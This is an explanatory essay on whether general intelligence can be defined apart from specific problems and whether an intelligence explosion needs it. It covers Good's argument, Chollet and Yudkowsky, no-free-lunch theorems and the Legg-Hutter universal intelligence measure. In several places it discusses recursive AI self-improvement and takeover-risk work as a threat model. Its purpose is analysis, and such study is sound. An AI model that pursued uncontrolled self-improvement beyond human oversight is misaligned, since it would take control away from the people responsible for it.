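# Can general intelligence be defined apart from specific problems, and does an intelligence explosion depend on it?

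## The intelligence explosion argument and the objection that intelligence is always for a problem

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine ability, far beyond the human level, driven by machines that improve machines. The statistician I. J. Good named it in 1965. He argued that because designing machines takes intelligence, a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine than any person could, and the new machine could design a better one still.

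AI companies now use AI systems for much of the work of building the next ones, and the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached policy papers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, define an explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. They judge that productivity gains so far are too small to trigger one, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided and that many reject the idea altogether.

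This disagreement is partly about forecasts and partly about the word "intelligence". One program can improve at Go and another at writing code, but critics deny that such skills rest on a general intelligence that could itself grow. They hold that ability is always ability at some set of problems. François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning library, made that case in a November 2017 essay, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI, wrote a long reply. Both sides can accept that "general intelligence" means ability across a broad range of problems, but they disagree about how broad the range has to be and how much each problem should count.

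### Good's argument, step by step

Alan Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, puts early in a timeline of such ideas. Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it, in a paper that deals at length with memory and meaning in the human brain. Laid out with its unstated step, the argument runs:

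1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on (unstated).
5. An intelligence explosion follows, and it leaves human intelligence far behind.

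The repetition is only implicit in Good's text, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good also leaves unstated that "even better" has to mean better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, or the process stops after one round. The machine could plausibly design something better than itself if people designed it, because a designer who surpasses them ought to be able to surpass their best product. But Good compared his machine with any one person, and large teams design computers, so the machine would have to surpass the whole team.

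Good moves from a machine that surpasses people in "all the intellectual activities" to the single skill of designing machines. This step is valid, since a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at design. But the loop that follows depends only on design skill, and a machine's talent for composing sonatas or pleading in court plays no part in it. Good nevertheless concludes that human *intelligence* falls behind, not just human engineering. That conclusion requires each newly designed machine to be better across the whole range of intellectual activities, and Good's core passage gives no separate reason why better design should bring that about.

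In the earlier *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to "designing an even better machine", at which point an "explosion" will "clearly occur". This machine does not have to outdo anyone at every intellectual activity. That breadth comes later, as a consequence, when people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. In the 1965 version, Good made breadth part of the definition at the start. A critic who denies that general intelligence exists therefore disputes the opening line of the 1965 argument, but has to dispute the outcome of the 1959 one.

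Neither version requires a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something a whole research system can carry out, including its AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware. It also cautions that a change to one component need not improve the system's general research ability, which bears on Good's return from the particular to the general. A better chip-layout tool, for example, gives its owners better chips but may not improve their choice of experiments.

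### Seed AI, and three claims that are often run together

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for the system that would start the loop. Chollet's essay describes it as a first AI with general problem-solving abilities slightly above the human level, which designs better AIs and soon overtakes human intelligence by orders of magnitude. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky accepted this as more or less what he had meant. A seed AI therefore starts from a lower threshold than Good's machine, which already far surpasses everyone, but its abilities must still be general.

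A seed AI, unlike other learning systems, improves its own capacity to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement as this kind of gain, as distinct from a gain in performance at tasks. AlphaGo Zero, for example, taught itself Go in three days of play against itself and ended far above human players, but it became no better at designing Go programs. Yudkowsky remarked on how fast Go-playing ability had grown without anything he would call a seed AI. By 2017 he preferred the term "capability gain", meaning how a cognitive system's power scales with more resources and further optimisation, and he treated recursion as one input among others.

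Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, even if people still do almost all the work and even if the gains soon taper off. In this sense, recursive self-improvement can happen without leading to an intelligence explosion.

People who argue about the intelligence explosion often mean different things by "explosion". The word can mean that ability rises fast, far above the human level, or without bound.

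Chan and colleagues' definition is about speed. Ten years of AI progress in six months would satisfy it, whatever happened afterwards. Good's conclusion is also about how capable machines become, since his machines leave people far behind. Machines could do that slowly, passing the human level and continuing to improve over a century, which would give everyone time to get used to it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes both speed and superhuman capability in its account of an "explosive" transition from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence. It considers such a transition more likely if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously over an extended range of capabilities.

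Growth without bound is a much stronger claim, and it has two readings. On the weaker reading, ability eventually passes any given level, as it would under exponential or even linear growth. On the stronger reading, ability becomes infinite by a fixed date, which the AI theorist Marcus Hutter calls an intelligence singularity. Ord shows that growth can outrun every exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, so even super-exponential growth need not lead to a singularity. He is not sure that anyone working in the field expects literal infinity; modellers generally assume that their equations will stop fitting before then. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky also grants that the smartest possible mind would run out of atoms and usable energy, and could not expand faster than light. He compares this to a supernova, which "isn't infinitely hot" but would still kill anyone in a fireproof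 suit.

A proof that ability cannot grow forever would therefore refute only the claim about boundlessness, not the other two. This distinction matters for reading Chollet's essay, because in some places he denies that one can "arbitrarily increase" an agent's intelligence, and in others he denies that it would rise quickly at all.

### Chollet's chain of premises

Chollet lists his essay on his website as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", but Yudkowsky quotes its title in his reply as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The milder title fits Chollet's later description of the essay in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*, where he says it is an argument meant to question a dominant narrative and is nothing like a mathematical proof.

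Chollet starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that all search and learning methods perform equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. He writes that no problem-solving algorithm "can outperform random chance across all possible problems", and infers that, in the abstract at least, "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence".

Chollet writes that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, "it can only be understood with respect to a specific problem". In support, he observes that the AI systems of 2017 played Go or sorted images into 10,000 known categories, that an octopus has an intelligence specialised in being an octopus, and that a human has one specialised in being human. He puts this less starkly when he talks to Fridman, saying that every intelligent system has some degree of generality but is specialised in one category of problems.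 People are born with assumptions about objects, goals and time, and they pick up language easily, but they have little working memory and find it hard to think even five or ten years ahead. Once Chollet allows degrees of generality, the question becomes how much of it a system can have, rather than whether it exists.

Chollet's next premise is that intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment acting together. A brain on its own, in his view, has only potential intelligence. He told Fridman that believers in an explosion instead treat intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, "like the height of a building". In the essay, he asks whether a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor would learn to use eight limbs, or survive more than a few days. The human brain is built for hands that grasp and eyes in a moving head. He says culture matters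 too, citing children who grew up in the wild and, by his account, could not acquire language on their return. He locates most of human problem-solving in books, computers, institutions and other people. Even Einstein, he argues, needed the right problem at the right time, and might otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

So improving the brain alone should not achieve much. Chollet compares it to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more. When one part of a connected system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. He gave Fridman the example of a device that measures its own acceleration and uses its engine to add more in proportion. In the real world, air resistance would limit its speed, and without air something else would, perhaps the speed of light. Chollet also describes science as a self-improving system, and thinks it has made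 only linear progress while consuming exponentially more resources. He argues that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, but that no single such AI will be able to build one superior to itself, just as no single person can today.

These premises do not all depend on one another. In a one-sentence summary on his website, Chollet says that believers in an intelligence explosion misunderstand both the nature of intelligence and the behaviour of self-augmenting systems. The bottleneck argument concerns the second claim, and it could hold even if the first were mistaken. A machine with perfectly general abilities might still have to wait for experiments to finish, while a machine good only at AI research might improve its successors very quickly if there were no bottleneck.

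Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage. He addressed only whether Chollet's arguments are valid and did not try to show that an explosion will happen. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains how individuals changed history, but disagreed with the essay's title and its claim that science is not accelerating.

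### Three questions

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent observes and acts on. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

Chollet's opening premises depend on whether general intelligence can be defined without naming specific problems. Good's definition names none, but it refers to the intellectual activities of people, so it still relies on a list of human activities. A definition without such a list would have to cover agents in every possible environment and say how much success in each one counts. If all environments count equally, the no-free-lunch theorem looks like a serious obstacle, and if some count more, the weights need to be justified.

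**Is general intelligence one measurable quantity?** Even if general intelligence can be defined, it may be a bundle of separate abilities with no common scale. Chollet told Fridman that intelligence is "very multidimensional" and that talk of a human level wrongly assumes a single axis. Chan and colleagues allow that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics long before they do so generally. Whether such a system is above the human level would depend on the domain. The relevant evidence is whether people who score high on one test tend to score high on others, and whether the same is true of AI systems.

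Good's 1959 version suggests that skill at designing machines would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that skill may not be narrow. AI research includes writing code, choosing which ideas to test, running experiments and judging the results, and Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the frictions that could slow progress. If a machine needs most human abilities to do all of that, an explosion would require general intelligence in practice, whether or not it can be formally defined. A feedback loop confined to AI research could also speed up that research sharply for a time while producing much smaller gains elsewhere. Agents can quickly test changes to their own software, while progress in biology might have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world. Such a loop would count as an explosion if the term is defined by speed, but it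 would fall well short of what Good predicted.

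## Theorems showing that no method is best on every problem

Chollet's case against general intelligence starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern how methods compare when every possible problem counts equally. One branch covers learning, in which a method sees labeled examples and has to label new ones. The other covers search, in which a method tries candidates one at a time to find a good one. David Wolpert published the learning theorem in 1996, and he and William Macready published the search theorem in 1997.

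### What the theorems prove

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, treat a search problem as a function f that gives a score to each candidate in a finite set. The candidates might be drug mixtures, for example, and the scores their recovery rates. An algorithm repeatedly picks a candidate it has not yet tried and gets its score. Wolpert and Macready count only how many different candidates the algorithm tries, so their result does not depend on computing time.

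Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, write the theorem compactly. For any two search algorithms a and b, any number k, and any rule c for grading a list of scores,

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

where both sums run over all functions f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that algorithm a has found on f after m tries. The symbol δ stands for 1 if the grade equals k and for 0 if it does not, so each side of the equation just counts functions. Algorithm a earns the grade k on exactly as many functions as algorithm b does. Since that is true of every grade, their averages are equal too. An algorithm that climbs towards higher scores is no better on this average at finding a high score than one that heads downhill, and neither of them beats trying candidates at random.

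Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the learning theorem with someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and predicts before each bowl, based on the earlier ones, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule, however sensible, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule therefore has an expected error of 1/2. Wolpert's theorem extends this to learning from labelled examples. With two possible labels, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on examples outside its training set if all possible situations are weighted equally.

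That proviso does all the work, in learning and in search alike.

### Three points and eight functions

A small example shows the effect of averaging over all functions with equal weight. Each of three points has the value 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. The task is to find a 1 in as few tries as possible.

| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | First 1 found, starting from point 1 | First 1 found, starting from point 3 |
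|---|---|---|
| 000 | never | never |
| 001 | step 3 | step 1 |
| 010 | step 2 | step 2 |
| 011 | step 2 | step 1 |
| 100 | step 1 | step 3 |
| 101 | step 1 | step 1 |
| 110 | step 1 | step 2 |
| 111 | step 1 | step 1 |

Both searchers find a 1 at step one for four functions, at step two for two functions and at step three for one, and both fail on 000. Any other order gives the same tally, because half of the eight functions have a 1 at whichever point is checked first, half of the remaining four have a 1 at whichever point is checked second, and so on. Seeing a 0 gives no information about the remaining points, so a searcher cannot use it to make a better choice of where to look next.

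Now suppose that only the non-decreasing functions can occur: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A searcher who starts from point 3 finds a 1 immediately on three of the four, and can stop after seeing a 0 there because the function must be 000. A searcher who starts from point 1 needs one step for 111, two for 011 and three for 001. On the functions that contain a 1, the searcher who starts from point 1 therefore takes two steps on average, while the one who starts from point 3 takes one.

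The better searcher wins because it looks first where these functions have their 1s. On the mirror-image set (000, 100, 110 and 111), it would lose by the same margin. A learning method likewise has built-in assumptions, called its inductive bias, that make it favor some patterns over others before it receives any data.

### Which sets of problems the theorem covers

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that, when all functions in a set are equally likely, the search theorem holds for that set if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set always produces another function in the set. The set of non-decreasing functions is not closed under permutation, because shuffling 001 can give 010.

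Shuffling never changes how many 1s a function has. The eight functions therefore fall into four groups, those with zero, one, two or three 1s, and a closed set must contain all or none of each group. That leaves 15 closed sets out of the 255 possible non-empty sets. With eight points instead of three, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 511 closed sets out of about 10^77.

Those counts show that the theorem is almost irrelevant only if every set of functions is equally likely to be the one that matters. This is the disputed assumption again, applied to sets of functions instead of individual functions. Igel and Toussaint have a better argument. In most practical problems some candidates are neighbours, such as two drug mixtures that differ by a milligram. If moving to a neighbour can never change the score from the worst value to the best, the set is not closed, because some shuffle would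 make the worst and best candidates neighbours. A limit on the number of local minima also rules out closure if it is below the largest number possible, because some shuffle would exceed it.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint extended the condition to cases where some functions are more likely than others. Methods then tie only if functions that are shuffles of one another have the same probability. For functions on the real number line, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, given a mild technical condition, no such theorem holds except in a few extreme cases.

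### From the theorem to "no general intelligence"

Chollet's conclusion follows only if a general intelligence must beat chance on average over all functions, weighted equally, and the mathematics does not show that it must. Nearly all of these functions have no pattern, meaning that no program much shorter than a function's full table of values could produce it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an analysis by Rao and colleagues, who describe the equal weighting as the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. In such a universe, the next label is as unpredictable as a coin toss, however many examples a learner has seen. An octopus, a person and a superintelligence would all do equally badly, so their failure cannot show how specialised any of them is.

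The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes in the MIRI reply, called the theorem trivial and said that citing it about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". His criticism seems right about Chollet's inference, but it doesn't address a weaker theorem that doesn't rely on an average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state this theorem for "data-only" algorithms, which are fixed rules that map data to conclusions. Any such algorithm performs badly in some situation where another data-only algorithm performs well. Every fixed learning rule therefore has an inductive bias, which makes it perform badly in some situations where learning was possible.

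This supports the softer position that Chollet took with Fridman, that every intelligent system is specialised to some degree. But it doesn't limit how broad that specialisation can be. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also discuss results by Belot on computable methods for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. For every such method, there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in other situations too. In that setting, "more general than" therefore has a clear meaning without weighting the problems, and no method is the most general. These results give no reason to expect that a machine's successors will stop becoming more general, or that more general methods are easy to find.

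Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take a model as well as data. The model states what kinds of pattern to consider, and the user can supply a different one for each problem. The bias then comes from the user's choice of model, and the method itself is generic. But if a machine picks its own models by a fixed procedure, the machine and the procedure together are a data-only algorithm, and the weaker theorem applies to them.

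### What Wolpert takes the theorems to mean

Wolpert has not claimed that all methods are equally good in practice, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that he strongly emphasised this in 1996. He and Macready were also certain that the problems practitioners face are not evenly distributed. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes the even distribution as a tool for proving other results. A method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. Performance is the inner product of two lists, one describing how the method behaves on each function and the other giving the probability of each function.

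Wolpert argues, however, that regularities in the world do not settle which method to use. The regularities could favour any method, and averaged evenly over all possible distributions of problems, the methods again perform equally well. He imagines two scientists choosing from the same set of learning algorithms. One uses cross-validation, testing each algorithm on data held back from training and keeping the most accurate. The other runs the same tests but keeps the least accurate. Without some assumption about the world, their average performance is the same. Everyone prefers the first scientist's procedure, but according to Wolpert no one has yet written down the assumption that would justify it.

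Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he has put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He gives no good reason to suppose that problems come from an even distribution, or from any distribution at all. Averaging over distributions requires the same assumption about the distributions instead of the problems.

The dispute is about what anyone can justify before seeing how the world behaves. An intelligence explosion does not depend on the outcome, because a machine that designs machines needs methods that work on the problems it meets, whether or not anyone can prove in advance that they will.

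### Predictors ranked by generality

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers by comparing methods for predicting a sequence of heads and tails. He tries to show that some are more general than others in a world with regularities.

The narrowest always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is unbeatable for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Above it comes Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, this rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

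(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, and after four heads in a row it gives 5/6. If the true bias is 0.73, the rule's estimate is close after a couple of hundred flips, and from then on it predicts about as well as the specialist. If the bias is 0.07, the estimate approaches that value too, while the specialist's predictions stay wrong. On a fair coin the estimate soon settles near 1/2, so the rule's flexibility reduces its accuracy only a little even when there is no bias to find.

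Given the sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule drifts towards a probability of 1/3 for heads on every flip, but a person notices the repetition and predicts each flip with near certainty. Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the top. It considers every sequence that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, so it can learn any pattern with a compact program. It is an ideal rather than a usable design, because no computer can carry out the calculation.

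Someone who begins by treating all sequences of coin flips as equally likely cannot use past flips to predict the next one. After a thousand heads in a row, that person still gives the next flip even odds, because they assign the same probability to a thousand heads followed by a tail as to a thousand and one heads.

Yudkowsky calls this ordering informal, and ranking people above Laplace's rule is shaky. People spot patterns that the rule misses, but few could estimate a coin's bias from two hundred remembered flips as accurately as the rule does, so people are broader without being better everywhere. The comparison is still an answer to Chollet's claim that intelligence makes sense only with respect to a specific problem, because Laplace's rule works for infinitely many coins without information about which one is being flipped. Yudkowsky argues that people have the same kind of generality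 on a larger scale. In his example, natural selection never prepared people to walk on the Moon, but they can do it because reasoning from past experience works there as it does on Earth.

### How much a preference for simplicity gains

These examples are all about prediction. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, asked whether simplicity helps as much with search. Instead of weighting all functions equally, they weighted each in proportion to 2^−K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight. They argue that if some unknown program generated the function, it is more natural to spread belief evenly over programs than over functions.

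Under this weighting, some search methods do beat others if the set of candidates is large enough. But the gain is small. With any method, the expected number of tries needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

The proportional growth comes from functions that score 0 everywhere except at one point. They are simple because a description only has to specify that point. With a million candidates, that takes about 20 bits, compared with about a million bits for a typical random function that takes only two values. But every failed try returns the same 0, which doesn't indicate where to look next, so any method needs about 500,000 tries on average to find the point. As a group, these functions keep at least a fixed share of the total weight however many candidates there are, which is enough to produce the growth.

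Everitt and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. The growth rate that their proof guarantees may be minute, around 2^−100 per candidate for a search program 100 bits long, so methods can still differ enormously in practice. Their result does show that a simple world can be easy to predict but hard to search. Designing a better AI system is partly a search through possible designs. A simple world helps that search less than having good designs whose neighbours are nearly as good, as in Igel and Toussaint's argument. Wolpert treats the preference for short programs as one more assumption about the world, and considers it consistent with his theorems.

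### LeCun, Hassabis and the limits of finite minds

The argument became public again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

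Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. By generality he meant that a system's architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this respect, he said, brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. Although machines now play chess better than people do, he was more impressed that people had invented it.

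Two months later, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) argued the opposing case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They deny that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is objectively good at chess. They say he is good for a human, but a programmer can fairly easily write a program that plays far better. In reply to Hassabis, they doubt that brains are roughly Turing-complete, and argue that even if they are, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions.

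Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines shows that a system can run any program, not that it can find the right one from a reasonable amount of data. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, and so would a machine that tried every possible program in order of length. If "given enough time" may mean longer than the age of the universe, the claim leaves open the questions that an intelligence explosion depends on. His remark about inventing chess is more useful because it concerns what people have done with the resources they have.

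Goldfeder and colleagues argue that finite resources make a system narrow. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and then, as if restating it, argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks must devote almost no energy to each. This is a separate argument, because the theorem does not involve energy and would hold even for a searcher with unlimited computing power. The energy argument also assumes that every task needs its own share, which is false when tasks have something in common. Laplace's rule, for example, handles infinitely many coin biases with one short formula, so it needs no extra energy for each bias. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves grant that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure, and that it does harm when they compete for capacity.

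So finite resources imply that no system can be excellent at everything, and that a specialist will often do better at its own task. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting the shapes of proteins by focusing on that one problem. They doubt that a single AI system asked to predict protein shapes and also fold laundry would match it, unless the system had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. This is a large exception, because a system that can build or call on a specialist whenever it needs one has a broad range of abilities, whatever its parts look like. People have already done this with chess by writing programs that no grandmaster can beat.

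The phrase "an infinitesimal fraction" is accurate, but it applies to every finite system. A rule that answers yes or no on the basis of thirty yes-or-no features has to cover about a billion combinations of features. Most such rules would take about a billion bits to write down, because nothing shorter than the full table captures them. No brain or computer could hold more than a tiny fraction of these rules. Since a human, an octopus and any future machine would all score practically zero by this standard, it cannot show that humans are narrow compared with anything else. The fraction also counts every function equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. If nearly all the problems that arise in the world have structure, being unable to represent functions without structure hardly matters.

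LeCun's better evidence is chess. Its rules fit on a page, so it belongs among the structured problems, yet people are much worse at it than machines. Goldfeder and colleagues add that some animals can echolocate and people cannot, and that many planning problems become intractable in the worst case. Human ability therefore has gaps even within the problems that matter. These examples show that people are not the upper limit of generality, but they do not rule out that some systems are more general than others.

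Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, and they acknowledge that this is close to a definition Chollet proposed in 2019. They do not define "useful". They also decline to call the system general, but designing AI systems is a task humans do, so a system that met their definition could learn to do it better than people can, and skill at designing machines drives the loop in Good's argument.

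## Formal definitions that average over all possible problems

The no-free-lunch theorem applies only if every problem counts equally, so a definition of general intelligence can avoid it by giving some problems more weight than others. The best-known attempt is a measure called universal intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled many informal definitions into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically. Their formula does not specify a particular problem, so it directly counters Chollet's claim that intelligence makes sense only with respect to one.

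### Building the measure

On each turn, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Anything that chooses its next action from the history so far can be an agent, including a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but what earns reward differs between environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, it does best by guessing one head every time. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count can notice and change its guess.

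Comparing agents requires deciding how much early rewards count relative to later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns the second is ahead, with 936 against about 900. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then has its own schedule of rewards, which can come early or late. This avoids fixing how far ahead an agent should look, which they did not want to do because some task always requires looking further. V is the total reward an agent can expect in a given environment.

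The "wide range" consists of every computable environment, that is, every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so equal weights could not add up to 1. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already depend on this principle. For example, the accepted continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

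They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the shortest-program length that Everitt and colleagues later used for search. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. How short depends on the computer that runs the program, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference computer. With weights of 2^−K, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

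Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. The weights add up to no more than 1 and neither does any V, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter argue informally that this measure ranks familiar machines in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess, and chess is complex enough to carry little weight in the average. A simple learner that records which actions have paid off after which observations beats Deep Blue. A learner that remembers two steps scores higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still, because it can give up a small reward now for a larger one next turn. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so they accept that people may not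 score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### Two agents and two buttons

A toy case shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments and an agent has two buttons, left and right. On turn k, an environment gives a reward of either 2^−k or nothing, so the total cannot exceed 1. The first environment rewards every press of the left button, the second rewards every press of the right button, and the third rewards every press that differs from the previous one. One agent always presses left, and another alternates, starting with left.

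| Environment | Total for "always left" | Total for "alternate" | Weight on computer A | Weight on computer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Right pays | 0 | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Switching pays | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

On computer A, the agent that always presses left scores 0.5 and the alternating agent scores about 0.44. On computer B, they score about 0.13 and 0.31, so the ranking reverses. The only difference is that the program for "left pays" is one bit long on computer A and three bits long on computer B, and the reverse is true of "right pays".

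### AIXI, the agent at the top

Legg and Hutter derived their measure from Hutter's earlier work on an ideal agent called AIXI. At every turn, AIXI considers all the computable environments that could have produced its history so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across these environments. AIXI has the highest universal intelligence because it maximises the same weighted sum that defines the score.

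No computer can run AIXI or calculate anyone's exact score, because no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, someone could use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of at least a billion bits. But that program might be only a few thousand bits long, so the string it prints would have a complexity of a few thousand bits at most, which is a contradiction.

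Legg and Hutter accept this. They compare their definition with the mathematical definition of randomness, which is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

A computable agent can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with a lookup table that lists what AIXI would do in every possible history up to some number of turns. Later rewards count for less and less in the score, so whatever happens after the table runs out hardly affects it. With two possible observations per turn, a table for 100 turns would need about 10^30 rows for the last turn alone, and there is no general method for filling them in. The proof shows that a finite machine could score nearly as well as AIXI, but not that anyone could build one. Legg and Hutter do not mind that a lookup table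 could score so well, since they care about what an agent achieves and not how.

### Rigging the reference computer

Any universal computer can simulate any other with a translation program, so changing the reference computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of computer could still change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the computers were simple.

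Leike and Hutter show that the effect can be as large as possible. In one of their proofs, they find AIXI's first action and construct an environment that gives no reward forever after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. They then choose a reference computer that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

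Leike and Hutter also prove that a poor agent can score close to the maximum. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, they construct an environment that behaves like an ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. They then give this environment much more weight than everything else. An AIXI that uses these weights follows the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns whether the punishment is real, because its observations would be the same either way until it broke the rule. This AIXI has the highest possible score under these weights, so an agent that always does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

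Prediction does not have this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the reference computer adds only a limited number of errors when an ideal predictor forecasts a computable sequence. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, so evidence eventually corrects its starting assumptions. An agent that never presses a button gets no evidence about what the button does, so its wrong assumptions about the button can persist.

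An obvious remedy is to allow only natural reference computers. One could require that short programs translate between the chosen computer and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard one. The requirement is also weaker than it looks. For a rigged computer on which AIXI obeys the rule until it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, Leike and Hutter's formula implies that translation in one direction adds only ten bits to a program's length. In the other direction, the added length depends mainly on the rule's complexity, which is low if the rule is to do nothing. Markus Müller looked for a natural choice by studying how easily universal computers simulate one another, hoping to find a stable distribution over them, but he found that none exists.

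The weights can't be dropped either. Belot could rank some sequence predictors by generality without them, but Leike and Hutter prove that this is impossible for agents in the class of all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, there is an environment that leads both to that point and then rewards one forever and the other never. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment. This applies even to Legg and Hutter's learner with the longer memory, so its higher rank also depends on the weights.

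Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, tries to compare agents without adding up rewards. He treats each environment as a voter that votes for whichever agent earns more in it, by any margin. If there were finitely many voters, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow would lead to a dictatorship, in which one environment decides every comparison. Alexander shows that this would be a bad test, because for any agent in a deterministic environment, a second agent could replay the first one's actions, ignoring everything it observes, and earn exactly the same reward.

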